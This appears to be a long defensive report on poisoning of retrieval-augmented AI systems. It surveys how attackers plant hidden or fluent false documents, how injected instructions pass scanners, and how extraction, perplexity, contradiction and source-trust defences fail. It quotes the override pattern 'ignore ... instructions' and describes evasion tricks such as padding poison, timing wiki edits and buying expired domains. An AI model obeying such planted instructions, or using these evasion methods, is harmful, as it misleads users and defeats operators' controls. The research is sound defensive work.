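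In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, Li (2026) tested ten popular text extractors on Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. A modern Office file is an archive of many small XML files, which store the body text, footers, comments, styles and positions separately. Li put unique marker strings in the places where text can occur and checked which markers each extractor returned. In 19 places, at least one extractor returned text that a reader would not normally see. In 12 others, at least one dropped visible text.

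Hidden injection exploits the first kind of difference. In Li's example, a Word report contains a claim, marked as hidden text, that the company holds a security certificate. Word does not display the claim, but common extractors return it with the rest of the report.

In silent omission, an attacker exploits the fact that an extractor drops some text. Li's pump manual gives the maximum safe pressure, 80 psi, in the page footer. An extractor that reads only the body drops this limit, so the model answers without it. Checking the extracted text for false statements would not reveal the problem, because the text contains none.

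An extractor that reads more of a file can miss less visible text but return more hidden text. In Word files, Tika dropped visible text in only one of the places tested, fewer than any other extractor, but returned hidden text from three, more than any other. Most extractors don't decide which parts of a file count as visible, so the operator has to.

Extraction can also change the meaning of visible content. A spreadsheet cell can store 1,000,000 but display $1,000, because its format shows amounts in thousands. Six of the seven spreadsheet extractors returned the stored figure, and only Tika returned the displayed one. Text boxes on a slide can read "Contractor indemnifies Client" from left to right while the extractor returns "Client indemnifies Contractor". In Word, a hidden "un" in front of a visible "authorized" is extracted as "unauthorized".

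Li tested five attacks of these kinds on four chat assistants and four coding agents, with ten trials for each combination. The attacks succeeded in 64% of the 400 trials, and every system was vulnerable to at least one. Hidden injection worked every time on five of the eight systems, and silent omission worked every time on four. In a separate test, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 received only the extracted text from four of the attacks, and all three gave the attacker's answer in every trial. A better model cannot recover text that the extractor leaves out, such as a footer.

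The attacks use features that many honest authors also use. In a sample of 2,229 files, mostly from government sources, Li found hidden text in 7% of Word documents, footers in 56% and speaker notes in 71% of presentations. About 7% of spreadsheets displayed a value materially different from the stored one. A rule that rejected every file with speaker notes would remove most of the company's slide decks, so a useful check has to compare the extracted text with what a reader would see.

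### Cleaning web pages and Unicode text

Operators can remove some common hiding places without rendering the page. On web pages, a sanitiser strips hidden and off-screen elements and risky attributes. For plain text, Unicode normalisation replaces variant forms of a character with a standard one. Operators usually also delete zero-width characters, which take up no space but can break up a word that a filter is meant to catch.

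In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Guo and Wei (2026) measured both on a benchmark of 6,200 artificial social-media-style pages. Their attack success rate is the share of questions on which the model followed an instruction planted in a page.

| Where the instruction was | No defence | Sanitising | Normalisation | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden element | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Off-screen element | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
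| Image description | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Accessibility label | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

Sanitising worked against most of the HTML hiding places, and normalisation worked against zero-width characters. Their coverage barely overlapped, so an operator needs both. Neither did much about accessibility labels. The low figures in the last column result from both cleaning and a defence applied at question time, which requires the model to cite a retrieved passage for every sentence.

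Guo and Wei also tested instructions adapted to get past the defences, using 2,350 pages crawled from real websites. The adapted instructions raised the attack success rate from 12.0% to 15.8% with sanitising, and from 4.3% to 5.4% with all defences. About half of the remaining failures involved instructions in the visible body of the page, which no sanitiser can treat as hidden. The tests used Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5, which are well behind current models, so the differences between defences probably apply to current models better than the rates do.

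Cleaning adds little time per question. Sanitising increased it by 3.1% and normalisation by less than 0.5%. Together, the two steps lowered the share of questions the system could answer by about two percentage points.

Normalisation can also damage legitimate text. NFKC, the common form that Guo and Wei used, turns 10² into 102. Deleting every zero-width character can spoil the spelling of languages such as Persian, which use one of them to control how letters join. NFKC also doesn't convert a Cyrillic "а" to the Latin "a" that looks the same, so catching that substitution needs a separate list of lookalikes. A cautious operator would run the checks on a normalised copy and keep the original text for display.

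### Comparing the extracted text with the rendered page

A more general defence compares the extracted text with what is visible on the page. The job renders each page as an image. Optical character recognition (OCR) then reads the text from the image, and the job aligns this text word by word with the extractor's output. Rendering also opens an untrusted file, so the renderer needs the same isolation as the extractor.

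Suppose the attacker has altered the character table in the supplier's guide, and page two shows 200 words, including the account number. OCR and the extractor agree on 198 of them and differ on the two shown in the accompanying table.

| Read from the image | Extracted from the file | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 40718823 | 51906642 | Altered character table |
| modem | modern | OCR read "rn" as "m" |
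| (nothing) | Diagram of a centrifugal pump | Description for screen readers |

The extracted text has 205 words, including the five-word description, and 198 of them (96.6%) match the image. Without the attack, 199 (97.1%) would match. No sensible threshold on an overall similarity score would separate these two cases, because scores for ordinary pages vary by far more than half a percentage point. The job has to check each difference and give more weight to numbers, names and words such as "not". Here it would hold the document because of the account number.

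The operator can also index the text that OCR reads from the page image instead of the extracted text. The corpus then no longer depends on the extractor to leave out hidden text, but it will contain OCR errors such as "modem" for "modern" and may lose the structure of tables. Using the image only to check the extracted text avoids both problems, but the operator must then decide what to do with each mismatch.

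Direct evidence for the comparison is limited. Liu and Ming suggest it as a longer-term defence for PDFs, but they measure only how long rendering and OCR take, not how many attacks it would catch. Li found some support in Notion, a document application that lets users choose the model. All five Office attacks worked every time with Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which answered from extracted text alone, but none did with Grok 4.6, which also looked at the rendered document.

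Li's own defence, Prism, applies the rules of the Office format to work out which text is hidden, which footers appear and how each number looks. It renders the file only where the layout decides the meaning, using two different programs and a vision model to read the results. Prism recovered the correct text in all five attacks and in 28 other test documents, though Li also wrote those 28, using the same kinds of trick. In its checking mode, Prism compares an existing extractor's output with its own and reports the differences. It flagged 5 of 193 harmless files, a false positive rate of 2.6%, though some of the five contained real discrepancies, such as text outside the slide. The files came from a software project's test collection, so a company's own files might give a different rate.

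#### Cost

In Liu and Ming's test, rendering and OCR took more than 20 seconds per academic PDF, while their scanner took less than 0.3 seconds. For 5,000 such PDFs processed one after another, rendering and OCR would take about 28 hours and the scanner about 25 minutes. A nightly job could spread the work over several machines, or render only the files that the scanner flags. At the rates above, the scanner would flag at most about 500 of 5,000 academic papers, and rendering those would take roughly three hours. However, if only flagged files are rendered, a file that uses a trick no scanner rule covers would skip the comparison.

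Prism's processing time is just as uneven. Its rule-based part takes about half a millisecond per document, while rendering takes about 12 seconds. Li estimates that 4% of spreadsheets and 21% of Word documents need rendering. Nearly all presentations need it, because almost every deck contains several freely positioned text boxes.

#### Where the comparison fails

OCR errors are hardest to correct in figures such as pressure limits, where accuracy matters most. A dictionary will resolve "modem" and "modern" in an ordinary sentence, but it can't settle whether a limit is 80 or 30 psi. Reading the number again at a higher resolution, or with a second OCR program, helps to separate a misreading from a forgery, because a misread digit will often change between attempts and a forged one will not. OCR may also read text too faint for a person to notice, in which case its output will match the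 stored text and the comparison will miss the hidden words. Li found that a line in half-point type got past Prism's rules and a check of the text stored in a PDF, but did not try it against the version of Prism that reads the image.

Accessibility text differs from the page on purpose. The description of a diagram of a centrifugal pump may be the only text in the file that explains what the diagram shows, so deleting it makes the corpus worse. But if the extraction job keeps every description, attackers can put their claims there. A reasonable compromise is to index descriptions and speaker notes separately and label them, so that the model does not present them as part of the page. Scanned documents often store the recognised words in an invisible layer over the scan. A filter that deleted all invisible text would remove their text, so it is better to compare the layer with the image and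 keep it if they match.

Reordered text is difficult to detect because the displayed page and the extracted text contain the same words. Liu and Ming describe a font trick that shows "ABC" but extracts as "CAB", and say that no check based on differences would reveal it. That is true of a check that only counts which characters occur. A check that also compares their order would catch the trick, but it would raise many false alarms because columns, tables and slides often legitimately store their text out of order. Prism's checking mode therefore ignores whole lines that have only changed places. If each text box in "Contractor indemnifies Client" forms its own line, a reversal to "Client indemnifies Contractor" passes the check.

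## Scanning document content

Once the ingestion job has text that matches the visible page, it can scan that text for poison. A content scan is based only on the extracted text, regardless of who supplied the document or how they built the file. It may look for instructions addressed to a model, statistically unusual text, or false claims.

A document can have any one of these properties without the others. Suppose tonight's batch includes the pump supplier's invoicing guide, written in ordinary prose but with a forged account number, and the company's own security manual, which quotes a typical prompt injection to warn staff. A scanner that looks for instructions will pass the forged guide but may well flag the harmless manual.

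### Instructions addressed to a model

A pattern rule flags particular wording, such as "ignore" or "disregard" within a few words of "instructions". It catches attackers who reuse well-known phrases, and a reviewer can see which words triggered it.

Pattern rules miss malicious instructions that are reworded. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) tested an engine that combines such rules with other techniques on 50 business documents generated by a language model. Thirty of the documents contained a paraphrased instruction. The engine caught 22 of these (73%) and wrongly flagged 2 of the 20 harmless documents (10%). It caught all 18 instructions to leak data, change the model's role or misuse a tool, but only one of the six that asked for the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions. One component, which looks for stretches of text that differ from their surroundings, caught nothing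 on its own because the planted sentences had the same businesslike tone as the rest. For example, one politely asked the model to display its system prompt so that an auditor could verify the configuration.

#### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier should cope better with rewording. It is usually a small language model trained on labelled examples of harmless text and injections. It gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and the job flags texts that score above a threshold, often 0.5. Lowering the threshold catches more injections but also flags more harmless text, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate (FPR) at the same threshold.

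*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested two published classifiers, both built on the same small model and trained on prompt-injection examples. ProtectAI's classifier flagged 4.2% of harmless samples but caught only 8% of indirect injections. Deepset's caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless samples. On a night when all 20,000 of the company's documents were harmless, ProtectAI's classifier would raise about 840 false alarms and Deepset's about 16,480.

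An operator can instead ask a general-purpose language model whether a text contains an injection. The same paper tried four wordings of that request on about 10,000 samples. With one wording the model caught 11% of indirect injections at an FPR of 1.4%, and with another it caught 93% at an FPR of 18.9%, so changing the wording worked much like moving a detection threshold. At an FPR of 3.5%, a classifier that uses a language model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) caught 68% of indirect injections, compared with 46% for the best usable wording.

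*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compares detectors at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, because a scanner in use processes far more harmless texts than injected ones. The paper sets each detector's threshold on the same harmless texts it uses to measure the FPR, and it acknowledges that this favours the detectors. An operator, however, has to choose the threshold before the documents arrive.

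#### Whole documents

Some detectors split a long document into overlapping or adjacent windows and flag the document if any window looks like an injection. If each harmless window has a probability p of triggering a false alarm, and the errors are independent, a harmless document with N windows has this chance of a false alarm:

1 − (1 − p)^N

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives the example of a 2,000-word document with 402 windows. If the scanner has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each clean window, and these errors are independent, it will flag a clean document of this length 98% of the time. To keep the false positive rate for the whole document at 1%, the rate per window would have to be about 1 in 40,000. Windows from the same document tend to resemble each other, so their errors are not independent and the true rate would probably be below 98%. Even so, a threshold that works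 on short emails may flag far too many long manuals. The paper's detector, DeFuse, caught nearly every injection at a fixed threshold of 0.5, but its false positive rate rose with document length.

Tests on whole documents are often small. *ResumeShield* (2026) tested its scanner on 104 résumés. The scanner caught 68 of the 72 that contained an injection and flagged none of the 32 clean ones. That result is encouraging, but a scanner with a true FPR of 9% would also flag none of 32 clean documents about one time in twenty. Such a scanner would give the company 1,800 false alarms a night.

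Deleting the suspicious words and keeping the rest of the document is riskier than holding the whole document back. With ResumeShield's other defences switched off, 61% of the attacks still succeeded after it removed the instructions it recognised.

#### Harmless text that resembles an attack

A scanner that treats every command as an injection would flag most maintenance manuals, because they are full of instructions for mechanics, such as "Close the valve before opening the pump." *AlignSentinel* (2026) addresses this by sorting text into three classes: no instruction, an instruction consistent with the model's intended task, and an instruction that conflicts with it. This is harder at ingestion because no user has asked a question yet, so the scanner can compare a document only with the operator's standing instructions.

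The security manual is a harder case because the sentence it quotes is an attack. Only the surrounding warning makes it harmless, and a classifier that reads one window at a time may miss that warning. Guo and Wei found a similar problem in the detector they used to check whether a model had obeyed a planted instruction. Of the 14 false alarms they categorised, 10 were cautious remarks about an instruction. An operator with many security documents should test a classifier on them before relying on a published FPR.

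Exempting quoted text from scanning would be unsafe, since an attacker can put quotation marks around a live instruction and the model may follow it anyway. The genuine manual carries some of the same risk, because if chunking separates the quoted attack from its warning, the retriever can return the quotation alone, with nothing to show that it came from a lesson on security. The best response to the alarm may be to keep the manual but make sure that the warning and the quotation stay in the same chunk.

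#### Attackers who rewrite until they pass

An adaptive attacker can keep rewording an instruction until the scanner passes it. If each version has a 10% chance of passing, independently of the others, an attacker who submits 20 versions has an 88% chance of getting at least one into the corpus. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for detecting injections in web pages, therefore counts an adaptive attack as successful if any attempt works. A detection rate measured on a fixed list of attacks does not account for these retries.

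### Statistically unusual text

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. The model goes through the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it. For a text of t tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₜ, the formula, as in *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025), is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/t) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₜ))

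If a language model assigns three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, their perplexity is about 4.6, the same as if each token had been one of 4.6 equally likely options. A perplexity filter flags texts with unusually high perplexity.

The filter works best on text that an algorithm has tuned to attract a retriever. One such passage from Zou and colleagues opens with "chanting when? someone doing se se come out sounded". *CPA-RAG* (2025) found that these texts often had a perplexity above 100, and that removing them cut the attack's success rate to below 10%. Clumsy joins between pieces of text can also raise perplexity. In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, the filter caught an attack that attaches a hand-written jailbreak prompt to a copied question to make the model refuse to answer.

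#### Why fluent poison passes

Zou and colleagues also tested the filter on their full set of poisoned texts, comparing them with all the clean texts in the corpus. A threshold low enough to catch most of the poisoned texts also flagged a large share of the clean ones, because the poisoned texts did not have statistically higher perplexity. Such tests are often summarised by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned text has higher perplexity than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 means every poisoned text scores above every clean one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

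Suppose two poisoned texts have perplexities of 10 and 14, and four clean ones have 12, 18, 25 and 30. The poisoned text has the higher perplexity in only one of the eight possible poisoned-clean pairs (14 against 12), so the AUC is 1/8, or 0.125. The filter does much worse than chance (an AUC of 0.5) because the clean texts usually have higher perplexity than the poisoned ones.

Perplexity probably failed to separate Zou and colleagues' texts from genuine documents because GPT-4 wrote the false passages. A language model generates mostly probable words, and other language models tend to assign those words a high probability too. The copied question at the start is also ordinary English. Genuine documents contain part numbers, misspellings, rare names and fragments of tables, which are hard to predict.

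It is unclear exactly what Zou and colleagues measured in their perplexity test. They name cl100k_base as the model they used to calculate perplexity, but it is a tokeniser, which splits text into tokens and does not by itself assign probabilities to them.

Four other papers help show how far the result generalises. *ADMIT* (2025) poisons the evidence that a fact-checking system retrieves, and *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) attacks systems that organise their corpus as a graph. The attack in *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) makes answers worse without causing the model to refuse. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) used GPT-2 to score Zou and colleagues' own passages, as well as poison that they generated from the same template for a medical corpus.

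| Source | Poisoned text | AUC of perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| *ADMIT* | Misleading evidence for fact-checking | 0.23 |
| *GraphRAG under Fire* | Written by GPT-4o | 0.53 |
| *GraphRAG under Fire* | Written by Llama | 0.68 |
| *Beyond Explicit Refusals* | Natural Questions | 0.55 |
| *Beyond Explicit Refusals* | HotpotQA | 0.76 |
| *Beyond Explicit Refusals* | FiQA (finance) | 0.20 |
| Kumar and Sahaym | Zou and colleagues' Natural Questions passages | 0.77 |
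| Kumar and Sahaym | Medical passages from the same template | 0.99 |

The AUC depends heavily on how the attacker writes the poison, which clean texts it is compared with, and which model scores the texts. It is sometimes 0.5 or higher, so fluent poison does not always look more ordinary than clean text. But an operator cannot know in advance which row of the table the next attack will resemble.

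Reversing a filter that has a very low AUC, so that it flags the most predictable texts, would turn an AUC of 0.20 into 0.80. But it would also penalise the clearest and most reliable genuine passages, and an attacker could get past it by adding a few odd words. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* considers this reversal for its finance corpus, where poisoned texts had an average perplexity of 11.4 and clean ones 20.1.

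A high AUC does not guarantee a usable filter either, because it measures only how well a detector ranks texts. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) separates this from how well the detector decides which texts to block at a low FPR. Kumar and Sahaym set their perplexity threshold to flag about 1% of clean passages. Despite its AUC of 0.77, the filter missed every one of Zou and colleagues' poisoned passages. These were less predictable than most clean passages, but none was unpredictable enough to reach the threshold. A lower threshold can catch more poison, but it also flags a lot of genuine text. In *GraphRAG under Fire*, catching 80% of the poison written by Llama meant flagging 60% of the clean text.

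*Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) tests a baseline that removes the least predictable passage from each set of search results. This method needs no threshold, but it removes a passage even when all of them are genuine.

#### Duplicates

The job finds exact duplicates by computing a hash of each text, a short fingerprint that is the same for identical texts and almost certainly different for any others. Zou and colleagues removed all texts with matching hashes, but their attack success rates did not change on any of the three question sets, because GPT-4 had written each poisoned text separately and no two were identical. Exact matching still saves storage, and it would stop an attacker who uploads the same page 500 times.

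A near-duplicate check, which looks for texts that share many words or have very similar embeddings, does not reliably find groups of poisoned texts. *ADMIT* measured how many words and phrases its poisoned passages shared and found no significant difference from pairs of clean passages. The check also flags legitimate documents, because companies produce many near-duplicates, such as successive versions of a policy or contracts based on one template.

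Near-duplicate checks may be more useful for finding the earlier version of a document. If an attacker forges the invoicing guide by copying last year's and changing the account number, the check will match the two guides, and a line-by-line comparison will show that only the number has changed. A genuine change of bank would look the same, so a reviewer can see from the comparison what to verify, but not whether the new guide is forged.

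#### Embedding outliers

An embedding outlier is a document whose embedding lies unusually far from the pattern of the clean documents. The defence DRS finds directions in which clean embeddings vary very little and flags documents that are far out along them. Outlier checks can catch text that an algorithm has moved to an unusual position so that a retriever will select it. They can miss a well-written forgery about paying a supplier, because its embedding may be close to those of genuine documents on the same subject. They can also flag a genuine document on a new subject. Pathak and Sharma's classifier, for instance, failed to tell planted groups of documents from legitimate ones in a thinly covered region.

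Kumar and Sahaym measured the false positive rate of several filters on four corpora. They ran the filters on passages retrieved for a question, using an ordinary CPU without a GPU.

| Filter | What it flags | Intended FPR | Measured FPR | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Unpredictable text | 1% | 0.3% | 0.5 seconds |
| Duplicates | Identical or very similar text | None set | 3.9% | Under 1 millisecond |
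| DRS | Embedding outliers | 1% | 10.3% | Under 1 millisecond |
| TrustRAG, first stage | Clusters of similar passages | None set | 24.4% | 0.1 seconds |
| Contradiction check | Passages that contradict others | None set | 42.0% | 7.3 seconds |

DRS flagged ten times as many harmless passages as intended, even though its threshold was set using clean documents. The rates could differ at ingestion, because passages retrieved for the same question resemble and contradict each other more than documents in a random batch would.

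#### Filters that detect how researchers made the poison

Some filters report much better results than these, but part of that success comes from the way researchers construct their test attacks. The RAGuard filter in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) compares the perplexity of different parts of a passage and flags an unusual jump. It also flags passages that are suspiciously similar to the question. Both checks suit Zou and colleagues' attack, which pastes a copy of the question in front of the false passage. (At ingestion the similarity check would need a list of likely questions.)

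Kumar and Sahaym deleted the copied question from those passages and changed nothing else. The retriever still returned 93% of them for their target questions, but the share that RAGuard missed rose from 19% to 76%. An attacker needs no special knowledge to make this change.

Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 evaluations of defences against RAG poisoning and confirmed that eight used poison containing the target question, which gives it away. Another five used poison with a different giveaway, such as repeated text or unusual length. In one of these, counting words was enough to detect the poison with an AUC of 0.999. Twelve of the 21 reported no false positive rate at the threshold they used. One of the twelve is *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, 2025), which reports that FilterRAG performs close to a system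 without poison. TriShieldRAG, which scans documents at ingestion, is one of the few defences tested with the copied question removed from the poison, and its filter failed in that test.

Attackers can disguise length just as easily. Kumar and Sahaym padded short medical poison with shuffled, meaningless words until it was as long as the clean passages. TrustRAG's first stage, which had caught all of the poison before padding, then missed 83% of it. A classifier that Kumar and Sahaym trained, but do not offer as a defence, went from missing none to missing 99% at its chosen threshold, although its AUC was still 0.95. An attacker who knew how this classifier worked got 98% of the poisoned documents past it.

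### False claims

None of these methods checks whether a document is true. Arguably, no scan of a single document can, because the wording of a text doesn't reveal whether it is false.

Suppose the genuine guide tells buyers to pay into account 40718823, and the forged guide changes only the number, to 51906642. If the supplier had really moved to account 51906642, the forged text would be true. A scanner that has only the text must give the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. Better training cannot fix this, because the document does not contain the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

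One of Zou and colleagues' poisoned texts gives the iPhone SE's release date as April 15, 2015, but the correct date is March 31, 2016. Correcting the date would make the claim true without changing the style of the passage.

Scanning can catch some false documents because they contradict themselves or break a known rule. For example, the check digits in an international bank account number would reveal most typing mistakes, but they would not catch an attacker who gives a real account of their own. Some false texts also contain traces of how they were written. When Zou and colleagues asked GPT-4 to support a false answer, it sometimes set the claim "in an alternate universe". A scanner could easily look for that phrase, but the attacker can just as easily ask for another version.

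A more serious objection is that a language model can often recognise a false date or a wrong capital city without looking anything up. It can do this because its training data contained the correct fact, so in effect it is comparing the claim with other documents. This helps with stable, public facts, but not with private or recently changed ones such as the supplier's account number. The argument therefore holds for claims that could just as well have been true, including many about the facts a company keeps in a private corpus.

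#### Comparing claims with other documents

If examining a document on its own is not enough, the job can compare it with those already in the corpus. A language model first lists the new document's factual claims, such as "the pump supplier's account number is 51906642". For each claim, the job retrieves the most relevant existing chunks, and the model decides whether they support the claim, contradict it or do not address it. The job then holds back the new document if it contradicts the existing chunks on an important point.

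In the company's case, the corpus might contain last year's guide and several payment records, all with the account number 40718823. The forged guide contradicts them all, so the check would find it even though its wording is faultless and its perplexity normal. In general, the check works only if the corpus already covers the claim, the existing documents are correct and outside the attacker's control, and the fact doesn't change often.

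The first guide from a new supplier contradicts nothing, so the check will pass it whether or not the account is genuine. An attacker can also avoid a contradiction by adding a claim instead of replacing one. For example, a forged notice might keep the usual account number but state that invoices above €50,000 go to a second account. Kumar and Sahaym describe an existing attack that presents poison as an update that doesn't conflict with earlier documents.

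An attacker who can add several documents may first plant some that support the false claim. The checker then has the same weakness as the fact-checking systems that *ADMIT* attacks. Zou and colleagues' successful attack on a model that judges claims from retrieved passages also suggests this weakness. Using independent sources makes the attack harder, but five web pages copied from one another count as only one source. The checking model also has to read the suspicious document, which may contain an instruction to report that everything agrees.

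The most common difficulty is that genuine updates also contradict the corpus. If the supplier really changes its bank, the true guide will conflict with older documents just as the forged one did. In a collection of news or price lists, new documents are often useful because they contradict older ones. The contradiction check that Kumar and Sahaym tested flagged 42% of harmless passages. At that rate, the nightly job would hold 8,400 documents. However, their check used a small model on search results, and a current language model comparing selected claims might do considerably better.

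The check is more practical if the operator limits it to claims that rarely change and would do serious harm if wrong, such as bank accounts and pressure limits. A person can then verify the few contradictions it finds, for instance by calling the supplier on a phone number the company already had. The check shows only that two documents disagree. Deciding which one to believe takes evidence about where they came from, so defences such as RAGShield combine contradiction checks with information about the source.

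## Deciding which sources to trust

Source trust is the operator's decision about who may write to the corpus and how much weight their documents carry. When two invoicing guides give different account numbers, the company needs to know who sent each one and whether that sender may change payment details. It should decide who has that permission before the documents arrive. It might let its finance staff and the pump supplier publish payment details, and admit public web pages only as general background.

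Trust is separate from both truth and authenticity, which means that the file is what the source published. The table applies these distinctions to five documents.

| Document | Authentic? | Trusted source? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signed official page with a mistyped pressure limit | Yes | Yes | No |
| An anonymous forum post with the right fix for a leaking pump | Unknown | No | Yes |
| A wiki page that a vandal edits just before the job copies it | Yes | Yes | No |
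| A page on a supplier's old domain, which a stranger has bought | No | Only on paper | No |
| A payment page that a dishonest employee edits under their own login | Yes | Yes | No |

Checking where documents come from would let in three of the four false ones, because they are authentic and come from trusted sources, but would exclude the correct forum post.

Some of these answers depend on how finely the operator defines a source. The vandal's edit comes from a trusted source if the operator counts the whole wiki as the source, but probably not if the source is the account that made the edit. The supplier's old domain raises the same difficulty, because the address is the same but a different organisation now controls it.

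### Allow-lists and expired domains

An allow-list names the sources the job may take documents from, and the job rejects everything else. The entries need to be narrow. A pump manufacturer's website may contain both its manuals and a customer forum, so an entry for the whole domain would let any customer write to the corpus. The company should list the manuals folder instead, and the job should check the address again after any redirect.

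The most direct official guidance on data sources is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It covers data for training and operating AI systems, though most of its detailed advice concerns training sets. NSA recommends using only authoritative sources where possible. But for pages crawled from the open web, it calls judgements about which domains to trust ad hoc and insufficient. It suggests relying on agreement between many websites, and advises organisations that cannot vet crawled data not to use it yet.

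The supplier's account number may appear on only one website or none, so the company cannot check it by comparing sites and has to decide which sources to trust.

A domain on an allow-list can also change hands. If its owner stops paying to renew it, anyone can buy it and put new pages at the old addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured this risk for image collections that developers use to train models. Publishers distribute these collections as lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately.

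In 13 collections, between 0.09% and 6.48% of the data was on expired domains, and the older collections generally had more. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. New collections were vulnerable too. Gathering the addresses for COYO-700M took nearly a year, and by the day of its release an attacker with $1,000 could have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images.

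A single domain that used to host a supplier's manuals may be enough to attack a retrieval corpus. If the domain has changed hands but is still on the allow-list, the nightly job will fetch the new owner's pages within a day.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used this attack, by searching for domains where both the images and the owner had changed. In a collection of 3.3 million images, they found one such domain by comparing how the images looked, and its new owner was serving advertisements. Comparing exact hashes turned up two more, but both were false alarms because the registrations had lapsed without a change of owner and the images had only been re-encoded.

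An ingestion job could use the same two signals. If a listed domain has both new content and a new registration date, the job can hold its pages until someone confirms who owns it. This check would miss an attacker who breaks into the supplier's web server, because the registration stays the same.

### Copying a wiki at a predictable time

Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random moment will probably disappear before anyone copies the page. Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker is much more likely to succeed by predicting when the page will be copied. Wikipedia makes a full copy of its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs work through the articles in order of their ID numbers, at a speed that barely changes from one copy to the next. Wikipedia also publishes the start time, so an attacker can predict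 to the minute when a program will reach a particular article.

Frontrunning is the paper's term for editing an article just before it is copied. Editors may correct the article soon afterwards, but the copy keeps the false text permanently.

The company's job has a similar weakness if it copies the internal wiki at 2 a.m. every night. An employee can change the account number at 1:58 and restore it at 2:05. The assistant will then give the wrong number until the job runs again the next night, while anyone who checks the live page will see the right one.

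Copying wiki pages at random times makes it harder for an attacker to time a false edit so that it gets copied. An edit that lasts ten minutes has about a 0.7% chance of being on the page at a random moment in a 24-hour period. The protection is weaker if nobody watches the wiki at night, because a false edit may last until morning.

A stricter rule is to index only revisions that have stood for, say, 24 hours, and to use the previous revision until then. This excludes every edit that someone reverts within a day, but it also delays every genuine update by a day. The NSA recommends both random ordering and a review period to organisations that publish such copies, but warns that both measures rely on reviewers who can spot a malicious edit. A wrong digit on a page that few people read could go uncorrected for months.

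### Hashes and signatures

If the company records the hash of an approved document, the job can detect any later change to it. NSA advises people who download published collections to discard any file that no longer matches its recorded hash. This works for documents that should stay the same, such as a technical standard or a contract.

Rejecting every page that has changed works badly for live web pages, where a change is often the reason to fetch the page again. Carlini and colleagues compared the images in LAION-400M with the originals, using embeddings instead of exact hashes. Nine months after release, about 183 million of the 408 million images had changed. They inspected a few thousand of the domains involved and found nothing malicious, so rejecting every change would discard a lot of harmless material.

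A hash is also useless if the attacker can replace it together with the file. A digital signature solves this. The supplier uses a private key to sign the guide's hash, and the company checks the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes the account number, the hash changes and the check fails. An attacker who has taken over the supplier's mailbox still cannot sign a forged guide if the supplier keeps the private key elsewhere. The company also has to get the public key through a channel other than email, or the attacker could send their own.

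A signature stays valid after a document goes out of date. If the supplier closes its old account, an attacker could resend last year's guide with its original signature. To prevent this, the supplier can include a version number in the signed text, and the job can reject any version older than the one it already has. The signature also covers the file, not the extracted text, so it would be just as valid on a PDF with an altered character table.

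NSA recommends that whoever revises a document sign the revision, and that organisations record every change in a signed, append-only ledger. After an attack, an organisation could use the ledger to find every document that a compromised account had changed. The guidance also recommends content credentials, which attach to a file a cryptographically secured history of its origin and edits, but notes that they cannot establish whether the content is true.

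Most documents have no signature. Even in the US government, where the Government Publishing Office signs the Federal Register, most agencies lack the infrastructure to sign their documents. A company that required signatures might have to reject most of its nightly batch.

### Trust tiers

Instead of rejecting unsigned documents, the company can admit them with less weight. Suppose it gives finance pages and the supplier's signed documents a trust value of 0.9, gives unsigned web pages 0.1, and ranks chunks by this formula:

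score = 0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × trust

When the buyer asks which account to pay, the five best genuine chunks have similarities from 0.70 to 0.81. If all five have a trust value of 0.9, their scores range from 0.76 to 0.837. A forged web page with a similarity of 0.95 would rank first on similarity alone, but its score is 0.695, so the retriever leaves it out. Even a perfect match from an unsigned page would score 0.73, too low to reach the top five.

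This works because the corpus has five trusted chunks on the subject. If the invoicing guide were the only one, and the next-best trusted chunks had similarities of about 0.4, those chunks would score 0.55. The forged page would then rank second, and the model would receive both account numbers. To keep the forged page out, the company would need a firm rule that unsigned web pages never supply answers about payments.

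Weighting can also exclude correct answers from less trusted sources. The correct forum post about the leaking pump might have a similarity of 0.9, but its weighted score would be 0.66. If the manuals supply five trusted chunks that mention the problem without solving it, the post is left out of the results.

### How RAGShield combines these controls

*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes a defence for US government agencies that treats poisoned documents as a supply-chain problem, like tampered software components. In the first version, from April 2026, each document has an attestation record that links a hash of its content to a signature. The system checks both, places the document in one of five trust tiers, and adjusts its ranking accordingly. Another layer checks new documents against the existing corpus for contradictions, unsupported claims and unusual numbers.

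The design is inconsistent about unsigned documents. Patil describes them as blocked at ingestion but also gives them a trust weight of 0.1, which would matter only if they entered the corpus. An operator who adopts the design has to choose between blocking unsigned documents and admitting them with that weight.

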